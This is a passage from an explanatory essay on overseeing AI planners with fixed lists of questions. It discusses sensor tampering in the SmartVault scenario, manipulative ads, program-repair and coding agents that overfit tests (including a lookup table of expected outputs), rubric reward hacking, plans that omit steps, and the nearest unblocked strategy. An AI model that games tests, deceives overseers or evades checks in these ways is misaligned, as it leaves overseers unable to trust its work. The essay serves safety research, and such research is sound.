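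Asking whether a dog is "healthy" normally works well because, in every dog the overseer has seen, working organs go together with being able to eat. A wide search also finds plans that leave a dog with working organs but unable to eat. If it is easier to make "healthy" technically true than to provide what people expect the word to cover, those plans get a higher payoff.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that value-neutral questions can't fix this. Suppose a system learns human concepts from a great many scenarios, with true answers to questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not to questions such as "Should we go ahead with this plan?" These answers may show how people use their concepts now. But people revise their concepts in sufficiently strange situations, and the revisions depend on what people value. The answers contain no information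 about values, so they can't determine the revisions.

*Implications*, which develops this claim, gives an example from a paragliding event. The organizers had legal and practical reasons for separating licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local license. The organizers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and chose one that suited their goals. Even an honest reporter can't avoid this difficulty, because there may be no fact to report until somebody makes such a choice.

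The post also tries to prove the claim. Suppose a method learns to answer a yes-or-no question from cases people find easy, never wrongly answers yes, and correctly answers yes in at least one harder case. Adding that case to the easy ones and running the method again should extend its reach a little. If repeating this could cover every case, a limited set of value-neutral answers would settle how the concept applies in any situation, however strange. That seems implausible if extending a concept takes knowledge of people's values, but *Implications* does not derive a formal contradiction.

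A system can also keep improving without ever handling the strange cases. One commenter imagines a program that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. Each round, it learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, so it handles new cases forever without learning anything more about astrology.

In practice, the overseer may be able to avoid strange cases. Christiano and colleagues treat any doubt about whether people are alive and healthy as a warning, so the overseer can reject the plan without settling the doubt. Another commenter suggests the reporter could answer "ambiguous", so the planner would look for a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe.

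Christiano and colleagues also suggest asking where a thing came from. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But it clearly did not grow on a plant descended from strawberry plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An overseer could likewise ask whether the dog's body got its present form through ordinary growth and healing.

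These replies work well when someone can tell that a case is strange. The mirrored dog wouldn't seem strange to an owner who had never heard of molecular handedness, and even an autopsy would find normal organs. The overseer could reject every plan that mirrors anything, but that would also rule out mirroring a diamond, which nobody would mind. A reporter that answered "ambiguous" for the dog but not for the diamond would need to know what people value in each. The overseer can avoid much of the problem by being cautious, but it will lose some good plans.

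### A regress of questions

Even a question about a plain physical object can go wrong if the predictor stops keeping track of the object. This can happen when the predictor works out only what it needs to predict the footage, even if the reporter still translates the predictor's model faithfully.

Suppose a plan tampers with every sensor so that they always show what they would have shown if nobody had acted. After that, some versions of the plan leave the diamond alone and others steal it. The real diamond no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor might stop modeling it and reuse that part of its model for the diamond in the fake footage. The model then contains only one diamond, which never leaves the vault. When the overseer asks whether the diamond is in the vault, a faithful reporter answers yes for every version of the plan, including those that steal the diamond.

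The overseer can expose these plans by asking, "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" The predictor must have computed the answer, because it can stop tracking the real diamond without making mistakes only if the tampering is permanent.

Suppose the plan builds a second AI that is more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the new AI will do, except that the sensors will keep showing what they would have shown anyway. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. An efficient predictor doesn't need to work out whether the new AI tampers with the sensors, so the overseer may get a "no" when asking about tampering. Asking whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors would expose it.

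In both cases, the overseer needed a further question to learn whether to trust an earlier answer. An overseer with a fixed list would need all the further questions in advance. A suitable question existed each time, and two examples don't prove that the chain of questions goes on forever. Nobody has shown that predictors of this kind are likely, but they predict the footage perfectly with less work, so testing their predictions would not rule them out.

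If one large network does the planning, predicting and reporting and shares most of its computation among them, the reporter could draw on whatever the planner had worked out about the second AI. For such a network, it is a good objection that a system can't plan a theft without having information about it. The regress is therefore mainly a problem for designs that keep the planner separate from the predictor and give the reporter no access to the planner. In those designs, the planner may have information about why it chose a plan that is missing from the predictor, much as a reader may not know where a plagiarist got an essay.

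Giving the reporter access to the planner wouldn't help if the planner is a brute-force search, because such a search contains no understanding of its plans that the reporter could use. The search can still select a plan that exploits a blind spot in the predictor, since any plan for theft that passes the overseer's questions is ranked by payoff along with the other plans.

### Manipulation that looks like chance

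An overseer who asks only narrow questions can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. The reporter may report both as chance, as with the man whom tiny machines pushed toward the number 7. The overseer can still find out whether the people on camera are alive, but not whether somebody has used a method beyond human understanding to change what those people will want.

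Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second ad, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends his time making them. He never notices anything wrong with his reasoning. If the planner aims for whatever the viewer eventually approves of, showing him the ad looks like an excellent plan.

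The proposed remedy relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it, so nobody has to detect it. Before seeing any ad, the viewer has no strong preference among, say, 1,000 ads that look equally harmless. In 999 of the resulting futures, he thinks a life devoted to paperclips is a bad outcome. The paperclip plan gets full approval if the planner consults only the version of him who saw the chosen ad, but 0.1% if it averages over all 1,000 versions. With averaging, the planner gains almost nothing by searching for the one ad that works.

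Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess and acknowledge problems with it. If the threat comes from another agent, the AI has to work out what that agent could have done instead, and it is unclear whether it could answer such questions even with an honest reporter.

Averaging can also favor the wrong outcome. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in most atmospheres and stay sane only in air close to what they are adapted to. Sanity would then be the unusual result in an average over many possible atmospheres. Christiano and colleagues would let arguments override the average, such as the argument that one atmosphere is closest to the conditions people evolved in. They would not automatically trust the default outcome, because it may include manipulation by someone else.

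### Judging a plan before or after it happens

The paperclip ad is also a reason to judge plans by *foresight*, before anyone carries them out. A viewer who learns in advance that the ad will make him devote himself to paperclips can reject the plan. Five years later, in *hindsight*, he will be delighted with it, so a planner scored on hindsight approval can do well by changing what pleases people.

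An overseer who asks questions in advance can still end up relying on hindsight. If the overseer asks, "Will the people affected be happy with the result?", a true "yes" means only that those people will approve, and the plan may have changed them by then. This question becomes more tempting as the predicted futures become stranger, because an overseer who can't make sense of a future society's technology and customs can still see whether its members look happy. Relying on reports written by those future people creates the same problem, so foresight protects the overseer only as far as the overseer understands what the reporter describes.

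Farquhar and colleagues found some support for not basing approval on outcomes. In their loan task, they compared two ways of approving the rewritten application. In one, a language model rated the rewrite directly. In the other, a fixed copy of the decision-making model used the rewrite to decide on the loan, and approval depended on how good that decision was. Under the second method, the model being trained again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite.

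Overseers who judge plans only by foresight also withhold approval from good plans whose value nobody can see beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. The researchers doubt that their method would find such a move.

Foresight can also fail because the AI influences what people expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper. They scored the result as −1 if the purchase failed to meet the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 if the purchase met the requirement at a good price. When the shopper rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the average score fell below zero. In one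 example, the chatbot falsely claimed that products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. When the shopper saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, the average score rose and ended above zero.

The two findings are compatible. The shoppers judged badly because they didn't know what they were buying, and the simulated outcomes showed them. The reporter in the SmartVault is meant to provide the same kind of information. An overseer who hears true predictions before anyone acts can learn how a plan would turn out and judge it by values the plan has not changed.

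### Which gaps a better list could close

For many of these gaps, the overseer already understands enough to ask about the harm, but the question is missing from the set. People understand test coverage, leaks in the eleventh year and the total amount of water in a river. Even the owner who has never heard of molecular handedness can ask whether the dog will be alive in three months.

Asking about effects covers many causes that the overseer couldn't name. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air. Such overseers couldn't ask about viruses, but they could ask how many people will be ill next week.

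In each known example, a question in ordinary words would expose the harm that the true answers left out. Adding those questions to the list would close the known gaps, but an overseer has no way to tell how many more such questions the list needs.

Recognizing manipulation can require a concept that the overseer lacks. "Will I spend my life making paperclips?" is a clear question, and a true answer would stop the ad. But the ad could lead the viewer, over many years, to a moral outlook that he can't yet understand. He has no question whose answer would show whether he will have grown wiser or been tricked. Comparing many futures might help him, because it doesn't require him to understand how the ad works.

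The overseer may also be unable to recognize that an outcome is harmful. Christiano and colleagues point out that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might take concepts people don't have yet. If a plan destroyed such life, the overseer could hear a full and true description and still see no reason to object.

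## Experiments with fixed checklists

### Programs that pass their tests

Programmers have long used test suites, which are fixed lists of questions about a program. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the result, so the answers are true as long as the tests work. A system that searches for any program that passes the tests is much like a planner that searches for any plan that does well on the overseer's questions.

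Early systems for repairing software made small changes to a faulty program and kept a change, or patch, if it passed every test in a fixed set. One of them, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct GenProg patches for only 2 of the 105. Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. If a program fails while doing something that no other test covers, the easiest way to pass is to stop it from doing that thing. Some patches from the systems studied also opened new security holes.

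Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. GenProg failed partly because some test scripts passed any program that ended without reporting an error, whatever its output. The researchers corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. This time it found no patches, perhaps because its search space contained so few correct ones.

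Later work called such patches "overfitting". *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) attributes them to incomplete tests and cites a 2018 measurement in which 73% to 81% of automatic patches for two collections of C programs were overfitting.

The problem persists in coding agents that write whole programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th percentile across runs of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points, although size was only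 a rough predictor.

One of the tasks was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. During one search, an agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it because its visible score was higher. Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, a program handled each feature separately and failed when a test combined them. One such program, a database, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

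More searching did not reliably close the gap. The SpecBench paper includes an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the visible measure than in realistic use, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

A list can also miss faults when nobody is exploiting it. Under human supervision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 83.3% of Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests. In nearly all its failures, it accepted faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite checked only that correct programs ran correctly, so its results were accurate but didn't reveal this fault.

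In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR found that maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR points out that, unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

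### Plans that leave steps out

A written plan can also score better by leaving something out. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, studied a formula for scoring AI-written plans for new companies. Each plan is a chain of $n$ steps, numbered from 0. Step $i$ costs $c_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$, and completing the last step earns $V$. The value $R_i$ of the plan from step $i$ onward is

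$$R_i=-c_i+p_iR_{i+1},\qquad R_n=V,$$

and the plan's score is $R_0$.

Now delete a middle step $k$ and connect the step before it directly to the one after it, while still promising $V$ at the end. The rest of the plan from that point was worth $R_k$ and is now worth $R_{k+1}$, a change of

$$R_{k+1}-R_k=R_{k+1}-(-c_k+p_kR_{k+1})=c_k+(1-p_k)R_{k+1}.$$

The company only gets this far if all the earlier steps succeed, so the score of the whole plan changes by

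$$\Delta_k=\Big(\prod_{i<k}p_i\Big)\big[c_k+(1-p_k)R_{k+1}\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the cost no longer stated in the plan, and the second comes from the risk of failure no longer counted in it.

Suppose a company plans to build a medical device for $1 million, get regulatory approval for $2 million and launch the device for $4 million. Each step has a 50% chance of success, and a successful launch earns $40 million. We can value the plan by working backward from the launch, in millions of dollars. The launch is worth $-4+0.5\times40=16$, approval and launch together are worth $-2+0.5\times16=6$, and the whole plan is worth $-1+0.5\times6=2$. Removing the approval step raises the plan's score from 2 to $-1+0.5\times16=7$, even though the company can't sell the device without approval. The formula gives the same increase, $0.5\times(2+0.5\times16)=5$.

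Deleting a step can also lower the score. If the launch costs $10 million and earns only $4 million, it is worth $-8$ million, and removing the approval step changes the score by $0.5\times(2-0.5\times8)=-1$ million. The score falls because a failure to get approval would have prevented the loss-making launch.

Manchuliantsau tried all 57 possible deletions of a middle step in 26 plans. Every change in score matched the formula. Since the formula follows from algebra, this mainly confirms that the scoring software works as described. The score rose in 27 cases and fell in 30, but every plan had at least one deletion that raised it.

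A language model then revised each plan five times, trying to improve it. It could add, merge or remove steps, but it was not told that leaving out work might raise the score. For 21 of the 26 plans, it found a higher-scoring version that claimed some progress without including the work needed to achieve it. It found a higher-scoring version with no such gaps for only one plan.

Asking about completeness was not enough to prevent this, because a correct answer about a missing step protects the overseer only if the decision depends on it. In a separate test, a judge model compared each original plan with a version that had a step removed. In all 26 pairs, it correctly chose the original as more complete but then chose the shortened version as the better plan.

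Manchuliantsau therefore added a gate that withheld the score from any plan with missing work and listed what was missing. In 47 of 54 such cases, the model's next revision filled the gap. The number of plans with a genuine improvement rose from 1 to 13. The model still produced higher-scoring versions with gaps for 17 of the 26 plans, and ten revisions skipped a step that the gate did not detect as missing.

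A language model reads the text of the plan and records what each step starts from and achieves, and the gate checks those records. When Manchuliantsau let a model that knew how the gate worked write its own records, the model got a plan with missing work past the gate in all six cases. A truthful reporter would give the overseer an independent record, though the overseer would still have to know which steps to ask about.

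The study covers one scoring formula and a small set of plans, and it did not test whether the repaired plans would lead to better companies. Its only author is developing a commercial version of the method.

### Training against a rubric

An overseer's questions are usually in ordinary language, unlike software tests. The nearest measured counterpart is *rubric-based training*. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. A language model answers a prompt, and a second model, the *judge*, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

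$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_kg_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their points by avoiding those faults. As with a fixed question list, the criteria for each prompt stay the same while training favors answers that get good verdicts. But the reward adds up the verdicts instead of requiring all of them to be acceptable, and the judge may be wrong.

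In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to separate wrong grading from an incomplete rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They also used a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not involved in training. On sample answers from the model before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

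To find grading errors, the researchers had the panel apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement or for a claim that the answer only implied.

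The weak judge's mistakes also reduced how much the model actually improved. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Under the weak judge, wrongly credited criteria rose about as much in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the smallest model.

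A truthful reporter would make none of these mistakes, so the second part of the experiment matters more for the overseer. It tests what happens when the grading is good but the rubric is incomplete. The three panel models compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

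In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and all the other scores fell, though safety fell only slightly. This resembles the result for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, where improving the qualities in the proxy made the others worse.

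Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the reason in the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that those rewarding the presence of something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those penalizing faults, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of faults it avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

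On a given prompt, the model tended to make more false claims when it met more presence criteria, but the proportion of its claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims, and a question about any single claim would not reveal that the whole answer had become worse.

The reversal rests on the verdicts of a panel of models. The panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but the researchers did not check its overall preferences against people in the same way. For judging without a rubric, they instructed the models to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they describe the trained model's weakness quite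 closely and may also have influenced the result.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the result varies between training runs. Their explanation also relies on correlations. They did not test whether training on rubrics with more penalties would make the reversal smaller, but they suggest this as a next step, along with revising rubrics during training.

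The experiment may understate the risk from a planner that knows the questions it will be asked, because the model never saw the rubrics during training and had to learn from its rewards what they tended to favor. When the researchers gave the untrained medical model the criteria, its reward under the panel's grading rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak judge, without showing the model the criteria, never raised that reward above 0.38.

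### When easy criteria pay for a missed critical one

In a weighted sum, a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and the critical one is advising that a sick baby see a doctor immediately. An answer that gives this advice and meets three other criteria scores 4. An answer that omits it but includes six easy reminders, such as giving the baby fluids, scores 6.

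*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this explains the reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found. The study trained another small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria for each case, much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states emergency advice clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which required that the answer not bury its advice to get medical care.

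The weakness was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. An overseer could test a scoring rule the same way before letting a planner optimize against it.

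The proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if all its criteria are met. It also rewrites each group as a single requirement with a "failure clause", which cancels the group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric keeps all the criteria during training, unlike Rubric Dropout, which leaves some out at random.

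Grouping changes what the model gains from meeting a single criterion. Let $W$ be the total weight of a group and $p_j$ the chance that the answer meets criterion $j$. If these chances are independent, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward in proportion to

$$W\prod_{j\ne i}p_j.$$

In a group of three equally weighted criteria, if the answer meets each of the first two only 10% of the time, improving the third adds 3% as much reward as it would in a weighted sum. At 90%, it adds 2.4 times as much. The model therefore gains much more from completing a group than from picking up isolated easy points.

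The study compared this method with several alternatives:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups with vetoes | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with only one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
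| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Cutting the answers' length by 42% made little difference, so long answers alone do not explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Partial credit within each group worked about as well as strict vetoes, and so did a single overall score. The benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together instead of rewarding each one separately.

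Mahmoud and colleagues could still be right to blame missing criteria. Even the best method in the table recovered less than two-fifths of the loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest to the remaining sum across groups, but the version with only one group has no such sum and did no better. That comparison is not conclusive, because the one-group version had a weaker training signal: most sets of answers to the same prompt received identical rewards. Still, no training criterion forbade burying the key advice, and the failure clauses, which add questions about such faults, added another 2.3 points. The summing and the missing criteria probably each explain part of the loss.

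An overseer who requires an acceptable answer to every question already has the strictest kind of veto. If the list includes a question about deaths, a plan that kills the cleaner is rejected no matter how many diamonds it saves.

Training on rubrics does not always make answers worse. With the weighted sum, appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models that saw no rubric both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, but in science one preferred the original in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%. This disagreement is another reason to be cautious about results that rely on models as judges.

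### Research plans that experts preferred

Human experts provided the strongest evidence for fixed checklists. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. For each research goal, another model drew up ten criteria from a published paper, and a frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. A plan earned credit for meeting a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, including having no overlooked flaws and not wasting money or effort. Plans over 750 words lost as many points as a perfect plan could earn.

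The researchers recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, with three experts judging each pair. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the untrained model's. The trained model did well on meeting the stated requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and expected research outcomes (73.4%), but worse on clarity about what to do (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%).

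These results are much better than those in the medical experiments, and several differences could explain why. The guidelines penalized faults in every part of a plan, and breaking one canceled the credit for a criterion, as ProRubric's failure clauses did. The model also had to keep its plans short, although the medical experiment with shorter answers suggests that this alone would not be enough. Goel and colleagues also stopped early, using the model from step 100, because after about step 120 the frozen copy's grades kept rising while a stronger model's grades no longer kept pace. They did not test which of these choices led the experts to prefer the model's plans.

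The guidelines included one on cost and effort, so a missing question probably doesn't explain the lower feasibility. During training, the plans' scores on that guideline kept rising when the frozen copy graded them but fell when the stronger model did. A truthful reporter would have prevented this kind of error.

The experts could object to anything they noticed in a plan, whether or not it was on the checklist, so their preference is good evidence that the plans improved. But they judged the plans only by reading them, with 45 minutes for each comparison. Nobody carried out the research, so the experts could not see problems that would appear only once the work began.

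## Adding a question after each failure

An overseer who learns that a passing plan was harmful can write a question that would have caught it. The planner then searches for a plan that passes the longer list, and the cycle repeats whenever the overseer finds another harmful plan.

In the factory example, adding a ninth question halves the risk from a random passing plan, to 1.1%, but lowers the risk from the best passing plan only from about two-thirds to about half. Adding a tenth question removes the risk.

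It does so only because there are no more than ten kinds of harm. Suppose the 100,000 harmful plans instead fall into 1,000 kinds, with 100 plans of each, and every question covers one kind. After 900 questions, the best passing plan is harmful about half the time. After 990 questions, the risk is about 8%, and getting it below 5% takes 995 questions.

The loop would reach that point slowly. With an empty list, an average of about nine harmful plans have higher payoffs than the best harmless one. The owner runs into these one at a time, adds a question after each, and gets a harmless plan after about nine failures. But the next factory brings a million new plans, and the nine questions cover less than 1% of the kinds of harm, so about nine more failures follow. The questions added at each factory cover roughly 0.9% of the kinds that remain. It would take about 600 factories and 995 failures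 before the first plan proposed at a new factory had less than a 5% chance of being harmful.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The payoffs in the factory are independent, so after the overseer blocks a plan, the planner's next proposal may have nothing in common with it. Real plans, however, have close variants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, described the consequences in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital.

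His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and eventually plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for administering heroin. The AI then plans to use cocaine, and after they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans to research a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the forcing, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to change its goal, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

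The next plan resembles the blocked one because the blocked plan had a high payoff for a reason, and its variants share the reason. Let $x$ be the blocked plan and $x'$ a variant that avoids the ban at a small cost $\varepsilon$, so that $u(x')=u(x)-\varepsilon$. A harmless plan $y$ comes out ahead of the variant only if

$$u(y)>u(x)-\varepsilon .$$

The more options the planner can consider, the smaller $\varepsilon$ tends to be.

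According to Arbital, for the problem to recur, the system must be searching for whatever meets the original goal, and the set of possible plans must be too complicated for anyone to describe all the relevant variants. A ban on playing in the center works in tic-tac-toe because anyone can check that no other square is almost the center. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define a win.

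Something similar happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet that used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole allowed a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not make the fleet less agile.

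Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the loop in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to score well in simulations of rule systems, many of them based on real regulations with the historical amendments removed. After each round, they turned every successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the rules. In five of the simulations, they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Many patches addressed how an exploit looked rather than how it worked, so later exploits often kept the old mechanism while fitting the patches' wording. Because a language model ran the simulations, the experiment is evidence about how the loop works, not about how real institutions would fare. The patches may still have helped, since many later strategies scored low.

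If the planner learns by trial, its next exploit need not be the closest one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied models trained against judges that wrongly accept certain worthless answers. For each of these answers, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. They then blocked one of the answers by rule in four runs, and in three of those runs the product correctly predicted which remaining answer the model would exploit first. The study covered errors in judging rather than gaps in a list of questions. But if a truthful reporter lets every uncovered harm through, the same reasoning suggests that a planner that learns by trial will first exploit the gaps it comes across most often.

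Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, largely agreed with the argument but doubted that anyone would build such a system. He thought that maximizing something while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties looked "totally doomed", so reasonable people would explore other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would also pick the best option from a rich set. A planner that maximizes a payoff subject to a list of questions is close to the design Christiano dismissed. Its one advantage is that the questions can be about consequences. The programmers in the story mostly banned particular methods, but asking "Will people still be able to hold a conversation?" would have ruled out the last plan whatever method the AI used.

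### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested using the patches as examples to generalize from. In his scenario, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner patches this by telling it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and gets a new patch each time. Armstrong wants the robot to work out what the patches have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all. The robot has to generalize to some extent anyway, because even the first patch has to apply in every room and every kind of light.

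He left open how far this can go. Ideally, a system given enough patches would infer restrictions far removed from them, such as not imprisoning small children. It might instead learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches. A rule such as "avoid damage the owner will notice" fits every vase in the example, and the patches give no reason to prefer the intended rule. In his article, Yudkowsky is also pessimistic, because he thinks human values are too complicated for a set of labeled examples to cover.

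If the possible rules are few enough, though, a learner can generalize with a guarantee. Suppose the true rule for which plans are acceptable is one of $N$ candidates. The *halving algorithm*, which *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) sets out, judges each new plan by majority vote among the candidates that fit everything seen so far. When the vote is wrong, at least half of those candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. After $M$ errors at most $N/2^M$ candidates are left. The true rule is always among them, so

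$$\frac{N}{2^M}\ge 1,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M\le\log_2 N .$$

With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most 9 errors, and with a million, at most 19. A learner that instead follows one surviving candidate at a time may discard only that candidate after each error, so it could make 999 errors with 1,000 candidates.

This does not help the owner who faces 1,000 kinds of harm. If any combination of them might matter, there are $2^{1000}$ candidate rules and the bound is 1,000 errors, which is no better than one failure for each kind. The bound is small only if the owner can rule out nearly all the combinations in advance, for example because a few general principles determine which outcomes are bad.

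With infinitely many candidates, halving gives no bound. Whether any other method can give one depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of the set of candidates. Suppose an opponent picks each case after seeing how the learner judged the earlier ones. The dimension is the largest number of cases in a row for which the opponent can call either answer correct and still leave some candidate that fits all the answers so far. Littlestone proved that this number is the lowest bound on errors that any learner can guarantee, as *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts.

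Some infinite sets are easy to learn. If exactly one chemical in an endless catalog is dangerous, a learner that calls every chemical safe makes one error and then knows the answer. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that even simple thresholds have infinite dimension. Suppose a solvent is harmful above some unknown concentration between 0 and 1. The opponent asks about 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whichever it was. The threshold could still be anywhere in half the interval, so the opponent asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on forever.

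If the concentrations came up at random, errors would become rare, because few cases would fall in the small interval still in doubt. But a planner, like the opponent, has a reason to propose the highest concentration that the list still allows, which is where the overseer knows least.

### Failures that cannot be undone

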